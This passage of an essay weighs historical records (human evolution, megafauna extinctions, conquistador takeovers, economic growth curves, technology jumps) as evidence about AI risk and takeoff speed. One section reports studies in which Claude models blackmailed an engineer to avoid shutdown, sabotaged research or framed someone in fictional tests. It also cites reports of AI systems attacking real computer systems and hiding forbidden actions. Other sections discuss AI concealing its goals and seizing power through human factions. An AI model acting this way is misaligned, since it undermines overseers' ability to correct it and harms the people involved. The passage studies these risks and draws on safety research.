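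A commenter on Pope's essay pointed out that humans seem to have had at least two jumps. One set modern humans apart from their relatives, and the other began with farming, long after people had language and culture. The climate may have contributed to the second jump. Farming began independently in several parts of the world in the millennia after the last ice age, when the weather was steadier and carbon dioxide, which plants need, was more plentiful. If the climate had been holding people back, the timing of that jump is weak evidence about how intelligence grows.

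Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, through AI systems that contribute to AI research or gather new training data. He expects these routes to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in AI capability, and predicted that no advance would catastrophically interfere with a technique in any of the 88 pairings. The main exception was techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new design might break them. Researchers can test this prediction by applying an advance and checking whether the alignment technique still works.

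### How good a record human evolution is

Human evolution does poorly on the five conditions that the climate record roughly meets. Selection has produced millions of species, but only one that understands reproduction and deliberately avoids it, so there is only one instance to study. If every possible rate of such mismatches seemed equally likely beforehand, one observed mismatch would put the estimated rate at 67%, with a 90% range of 22–97%. Even this estimate assumes that evolution and AI training are fully comparable and that the human case counts as a complete mismatch.

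Bones and tools provide evidence of our ancestors' bodies and some of their behaviour, but no fossil shows what they wanted. Human evolution resembles AI training only loosely, in that both gradually favour whatever does well on some measure.

Researchers don't agree on how to correct for the differences between human evolution and AI training, or even on the direction of the correction. Developers can choose the rewards and retrain a model that misbehaves, which should make a mismatch less likely than it was for humans. But an AI might understand its own training and conceal its goals, which would make a mismatch harder to find and correct.

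The outcome also biases the record of human evolution. Only a species that has reached general intelligence can ask how likely that was, so the fact that humans reached it is weak evidence about the odds.

### Studying trained models directly

AI researchers can train many models and change one thing at a time to see its effect, which nobody can do with human evolution. Kutasov and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used this approach to find out why the company's Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model received information that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models resorted to blackmail. Other tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

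The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved across the three scenarios. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
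| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone achieved little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, rather than facing one itself, did just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the material. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave).

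The advice conversations also improved the model's results on a broader set of checks. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

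These results support part of the evolutionary argument, because good behaviour learned in one setting failed to carry over to another. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and the failures appeared when the model could use tools and act for itself. But the cause was different, because natural selection has no equivalent of learning from stories. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, and decided that this was not the main reason. They think the model mostly fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

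Low scores on tests can't show which values a model has learned. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum discussion of this kind of training, objects that the model may have learned a stand-in that only coincided with ethical behaviour during training. The same problem arose with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the audits reduce it but don't eliminate it. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations, and they ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized models.

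In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could end up with different values after identical alignment training. This is better evidence than human evolution that rewarding the right behaviour doesn't determine a mind's values, because the researchers controlled what differed between the models. It is also more encouraging, because they could use the documents to influence the result.

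Later evidence from Anthropic is less reassuring. Lindsey (2026), whose team studies what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training had only narrow effects. Together, the two accounts suggest that alignment training can generalise widely, but that developers can't yet rely on it to do so.

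In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger similarly calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Experiments on today's models can't settle that worry, because the sharp left turn concerns systems more capable than any researchers have been able to test.

Researchers can at least look for goals inside a model, which nobody can do with a fossil. Looking inside is becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models think. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

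AI researchers can also measure selection as it happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common, and checks it against several training set-ups. The method's developers hope such measurements will help test arguments about training that people have so far mostly made in words.

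## Displaced species, conquests and economic history as stand-ins for a record of AI

Human evolution is a single case, so nobody can check what usually happens when selection produces a mind. People who argue about AI also cite records that contain many cases: animals that died out after humans arrived, empires that fell to a few hundred invaders, thousands of years of economic growth, and the spread of earlier technologies. Researchers can look for exceptions in these records and ask what made them different.

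### Species that humans displaced

Humans dominate other animals mainly through intelligence and cooperation, and AI may surpass us in both. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo calls this worry the "second species" argument. It has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will pursue large-scale goals autonomously, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control of humanity's future. Extinctions are evidence only about the last premise. Carlsmith finds the comparison useful as a two-sentence summary of the risk but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

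The table shows approximate losses among genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than about 44 kg over roughly the past 100,000 years.

| Region | Arrival of modern humans | Genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Evolved there | 20% |
| Eurasia | After earlier human species had lived there for over a million years | 35% |
| North America | At least 15,000 years ago | 70% |
| South America | At least 14,000 years ago | 80% |
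| Australia | At least 50,000 years ago | Nearly 90% |

Losses were smallest where large animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives the longest. Many of the American extinctions came as the last ice age was ending, which makes climate a rival explanation, but most of these animals had survived the ends of earlier ice ages. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for several thousand years after they vanished from the mainland, and disappeared at about the time people reached the islands. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement, when the climate was changing little.

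Humans were probably the main cause of the extinctions on islands and a major cause in the Americas and Australia, though researchers still disagree about the continents. In northern Eurasia, changes in vegetation seem to have mattered more than humans did. But archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed the extinct animals. Footprints in New Mexico also suggest that people were in North America by 21,000 to 23,000 years ago, in which case many large mammals lived alongside them for 10,000 years.

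People could have exterminated these animals without intending to, because large mammals breed slowly. If a population can grow by at most 2% a year and hunters kill 3%, it shrinks by 1% a year, and a million animals become a thousand in about 700 years. Over 25 years, a hunter would see the herds shrink by less than a quarter.

Two other human species also disappeared around the time modern humans spread into their regions, *Homo floresiensis* by about 50,000 years ago and the Neanderthals by about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthal populations were small and the climate was unstable, so modern humans may not have been the only cause. Modern humans also interbred with Neanderthals rather than only replacing them, and most people outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

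Many species have done well around humans. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, and rats and pigeons thrive in cities. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* lists mutualism, in which both species benefit, among the possible outcomes for people and AI. Cattle are a discouraging example, because their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627, and domestic cattle have no say in how they live.

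Of the five conditions that the climate record roughly meets, extinctions easily meet the condition of measurable traces, because researchers can date bones. They provide fewer independent instances than the long list of species suggests, because *Homo sapiens* is the displacer in every case above, so the extinctions are many results of one cause. Intelligence matters less if we include other displacers. The brown tree snake isn't obviously more intelligent than Guam's native forest birds, but it wiped out most of them after people accidentally brought it to the island.

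Correcting for the differences between these cases and AI is an even bigger problem. People design AI systems, choose what they will want and can switch them off, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who displaced them. That difference should make displacement by AI less likely than the record implies, but the record can't show by how much.

### Small forces that took empires

Conquests are a closer match in one respect, because the losers were as intelligent as the winners and had governments and armies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, examined three of them in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI.)

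| Commander | Force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons on landing in 1519 | Aztec Empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | Inca Empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | States around the Indian Ocean | Seized strategic ports by 1513 |

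Kokotajlo argues that technology alone can't explain these conquests. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, but their enemies could still kill them, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken Mexico. He thinks the invaders' other advantage was experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI might therefore need only a modest lead in technology and strategy to take power. It could also work through people by advising one faction until it effectively ruled that faction.

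Local allies did most of the fighting. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so the Spanish were roughly 1% of the army. Many of the allies were Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), by the historian Matthew Restall, describes as a myth the idea that a handful of exceptional Europeans did it by themselves. Kokotajlo treats winning over the allies as part of the skill that made the conquests possible. But the precedent then applies only to societies with divisions deep enough to exploit, and it partly involves rebels who lost control of their revolt to an outsider.

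Matthew Barnett raised the more serious objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, where he argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the Spanish won. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war. Barnett also noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas, and malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine.

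Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss of population would have left the invaders vastly outnumbered. Barnett answered that a state that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. The 90% figure fits the whole series of epidemics better than the first one, which killed perhaps 40% of the Aztecs. That first epidemic also struck after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and found allies. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

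Comparing regions suggests that disease largely determined how much a small force could take. Europeans took empires in the Americas, where disease favoured the invaders. Afonso took ports around the Indian Ocean, where it gave them no such advantage, and Europeans mostly stayed on the coast in tropical Africa, where it favoured the inhabitants. But Britain's East India Company later took control of most of India without an epidemic to help it, using armies made up mainly of Indian soldiers, though this took about a century.

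Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that he had chosen only successes. Starting from Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that the same period would contain a third case, and then found Afonso. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the conquistadors can't have failed against many others like them. But some expeditions failed against smaller opponents. The Spanish conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. To estimate how often a small force wins, someone would have to list every such expedition, including those that left little trace.

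The surviving accounts are also partisan. In *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in an undergraduate history journal, Gardiner notes that Spanish writers presented their conquest as a just war. The winners wrote much of what we know about Tenochtitlan, so the outcome of the conquest affected what the record contains.

Conquests show that a small group can take power from a much larger one, but they don't give the probability that AI will take power from humans. Researchers also have no agreed way to remove the effect of smallpox from the Spanish conquest of Mexico, as climate scientists remove the effect of ice sheets when they study the Pliocene.

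### Growth that speeds up as it goes

Economic history differs from the other records in having an equation. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that for most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more food, and more food meant more people. If so, growth should speed up as the population gets larger. A general form is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is the size of the population or economy, a sets the overall pace, and b measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and Y grows exponentially. If b is above zero, every doubling of Y raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^b, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, after which Y is infinite:

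time remaining = 1 ÷ (b × current growth rate)

Kremer found a b of about 1 for population. In a 2020 study of long-run growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman estimated b at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Starting from 3% growth a year, roughly today's rate, that gives 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

| Size of the economy | Growth rate | Years since the start | Years to the next doubling |
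|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0 | 19 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 19 | 13 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 32 | 9 |
| 8 | 9.4% | 41 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 136% | 59 | 0.4 |

The modeled economy becomes infinite after 33 years if b is 1, and after 333 years if b is 0.1. A real economy can't become infinite, so the result means only that growth would become extremely fast before something else stopped it.

This acceleration has stopped before, for a different reason. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s, as richer families chose to have fewer children. More food no longer led to more people, which broke Kremer's loop. Output has also fallen behind the curve. The world economy grew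 by about 5% a year in the 1960s and is now about six times larger. With b at 0.55, growth should have risen to about 13%, but it is about 3%.

People who expect AI to cause explosive growth argue that it could restore the loop. If software can do research, an economy can turn extra output into extra researchers by building more computers, without waiting for children to grow up. The ancient data would then show how an economy behaves when the loop is working.

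In 2000, Robin Hanson instead described history as a series of exponential growth modes, with the economy doubling about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster again under industry. Another step of that size would give a doubling time of 9 to 16 days. This extrapolates from only two transitions, and the 6.3-year starting point is generous, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

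### Whether the ancient figures mean anything

Nobody doubts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined whether this continued an older acceleration or was a one-off change. He found little evidence for an older acceleration and concluded that a one-off change fits the data at least as well. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

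A single population estimate can determine whether long-run growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. Commonly used estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth averaged 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% a year afterwards, which suggests acceleration. But some estimates for AD 1 are above 250 million. If the population was 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% a year before AD 1 to 0.034% a year afterwards.

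Garfinkel also looked at population estimates based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains that archaeologists have found from each period. In many regions these show short bursts of growth, often around the start of intensive farming, rather than a steady acceleration. The method works like a climate proxy and has a similar weakness. If people begin to leave behind more durable objects, the count rises even if the population doesn't.

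Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to use, but thought that discarding them left the question open and did not favour a one-off change. A history made of three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And growth since 1500, where the data are good, accelerated in a way that three exponentials describe badly. (He counted the slowdown of recent decades as evidence against his own side.)

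Roodman's reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b is 1, although any b above zero eventually leads to infinite output. Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above zero was the more important question. Roodman conceded that the acceleration may have come in bursts, because his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave output as high as that of 1820 only about a 10% chance. But he noted that a series of bursts like Hanson's also ends in a singularity if each burst is much faster than the last. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which uses the accelerating curve in a larger argument about this century, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

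Garfinkel seems right about the data before 1500, but Kremer also had evidence that depends less on those data. Rising seas from melting ice sheets cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. By 1500, the Old World had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed on both counts by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports a link between population and ideas, but it can't determine the value of b, because there are only four regions and they also differed in their crops and animals.

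### Sudden jumps in technology

A sudden rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous partly because it would leave little time to prepare. To find out how common such jumps are in technology, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible examples, many of them from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts, according to its account of the method (2019).

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from this search. For each new record, the group calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate had arrived at once. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in 5 years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of more than ten years. Twelve had at least one jump of more than a century that also clearly broke with the earlier trend. These larger jumps came from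 ten events, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons.

The rate of 12 out of 38, or 32%, is too high for technology in general, because people had suggested these cases as likely jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and roughly guesses that a third of those, or 8% of the 50, would meet the stricter standard. Even among AI Impacts' selected trends, large, clear jumps came only about once per thousand years of data, though many of those years were ancient and poorly documented.

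The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic cable was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar.

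*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster each year, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed for crossing rose about fourfold, because it reflected all those years of improvement at once. Somebody tracking speed and range separately could have anticipated the jump. AI could show a similar jump if its reliability rises steadily until companies can leave whole projects to it.

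Grace also describes the size of British warships, which followed an accelerating curve that, if extended, reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade before that, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

AI Impacts looked at two trends in AI itself. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The error rate in image recognition also showed no jump that large in 2012, when AlexNet, the program that drew wide attention to neural networks, won a competition. However, that comparison used only two earlier years of data. Both trends measure narrow abilities, and both series ended before the systems that people now worry about existed.

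### Technologies that took decades to matter

Other researchers look at how long inventions took to change the economy. For example, James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) reports. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to make much difference, and employers had to move workers into factories.

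Electricity was similar. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same belts and shafts. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also argued that extinction by AI has no reference class, base a forecast on such cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide AI's progress into stages: inventing new methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them, and the wider changes that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society while people remained in control. In a slide presentation, Narayanan cited early figures in which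 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

The 2025 essay rejected a fast takeoff and called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still emphasise slow adoption but give more weight to AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They think the pace of social change will still depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They want to study how to make trials faster.

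This record scores well on traces, because economists have data on prices, output and the number of users. It may fail on mechanism, because AI might do some of the reorganising that slowed earlier technologies, such as redesigning factories around electric motors. Slow adoption also offers limited protection against loss of control, since an AI could become dangerous inside the company that built it before most businesses had adopted it. Steam and electricity are better evidence about AI's effects on wages and productivity than about the risk of losing control of it.

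People who agree that AI resembles earlier technologies can disagree about which ones. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most buildings had one. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer.

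### How the choice of cases decides the forecast

The growth and technology records can answer the same question: how long would the world economy take to double once advanced AI exists?

| Cases chosen | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Growth in recent decades | About 23 years |
| Steam and electricity | Little change for decades, then somewhat under 23 years |
| Accelerating growth with b at 0.55 | 19 years, then 13, then 9 |
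| Hanson's modes | 9 to 16 days |

The longest of these times is more than 500 times as long as the shortest. New data on steam or ancient populations wouldn't narrow the gap much, because the forecasts differ mainly in which past events they assume AI resembles.

Barnett, who raised the disease objection to Kokotajlo, made a broader criticism in 2024: people often choose analogies selectively and use them as arguments for a view about AI risk when they only illustrate it. One researcher had compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may seem friendly when young and tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. Both comparisons show that an outcome is possible without showing that it is likely. Estimating a probability requires searching for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest the opposite. Barnett would prefer in any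 case to argue from how AI systems work.

AI Impacts' survey comes closest to such a search, but it also began with suggested jumps. Critics of Barnett replied that the most advanced AI systems don't exist yet, so arguments about them have to start from something familiar. His own forecast, in which people shape AIs to fit into society and regulation increases, extends current trends, and the critics questioned whether that is any safer than an analogy. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the chimpanzee analogy, because researchers can at least test whether a current trend continues.

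Climate scientists also choose their cases, and the ice age, the Pliocene and the PETM at first gave quite different estimates of climate sensitivity. But the same energy balance equation applies to all three, so when two estimates disagree, researchers can look for the difference in the forcing, the temperature or the feedbacks, and express it in the same units. They corrected the Pliocene estimate for the pattern of warming this way. No equation puts Pizarro's conquest with 168 soldiers, the extinction of a sloth and the adoption of the electric motor in common units, so when these cases suggest different conclusions about AI, researchers can't use the same method to reconcile them.

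The growth equation is the nearest equivalent, but it comes from fitting a curve to history, whereas the warming effect of carbon dioxide follows from laboratory physics. Its results also depend far more on its uncertain term, b, than climate sensitivity depends on λ. Changing λ from −1.6 to −1.0 W/m² per degree raises climate sensitivity by a factor of only 1.6. The growth equation's results range from permanent 3% growth to infinite output in 61 years when b is between 0 and 0.55.
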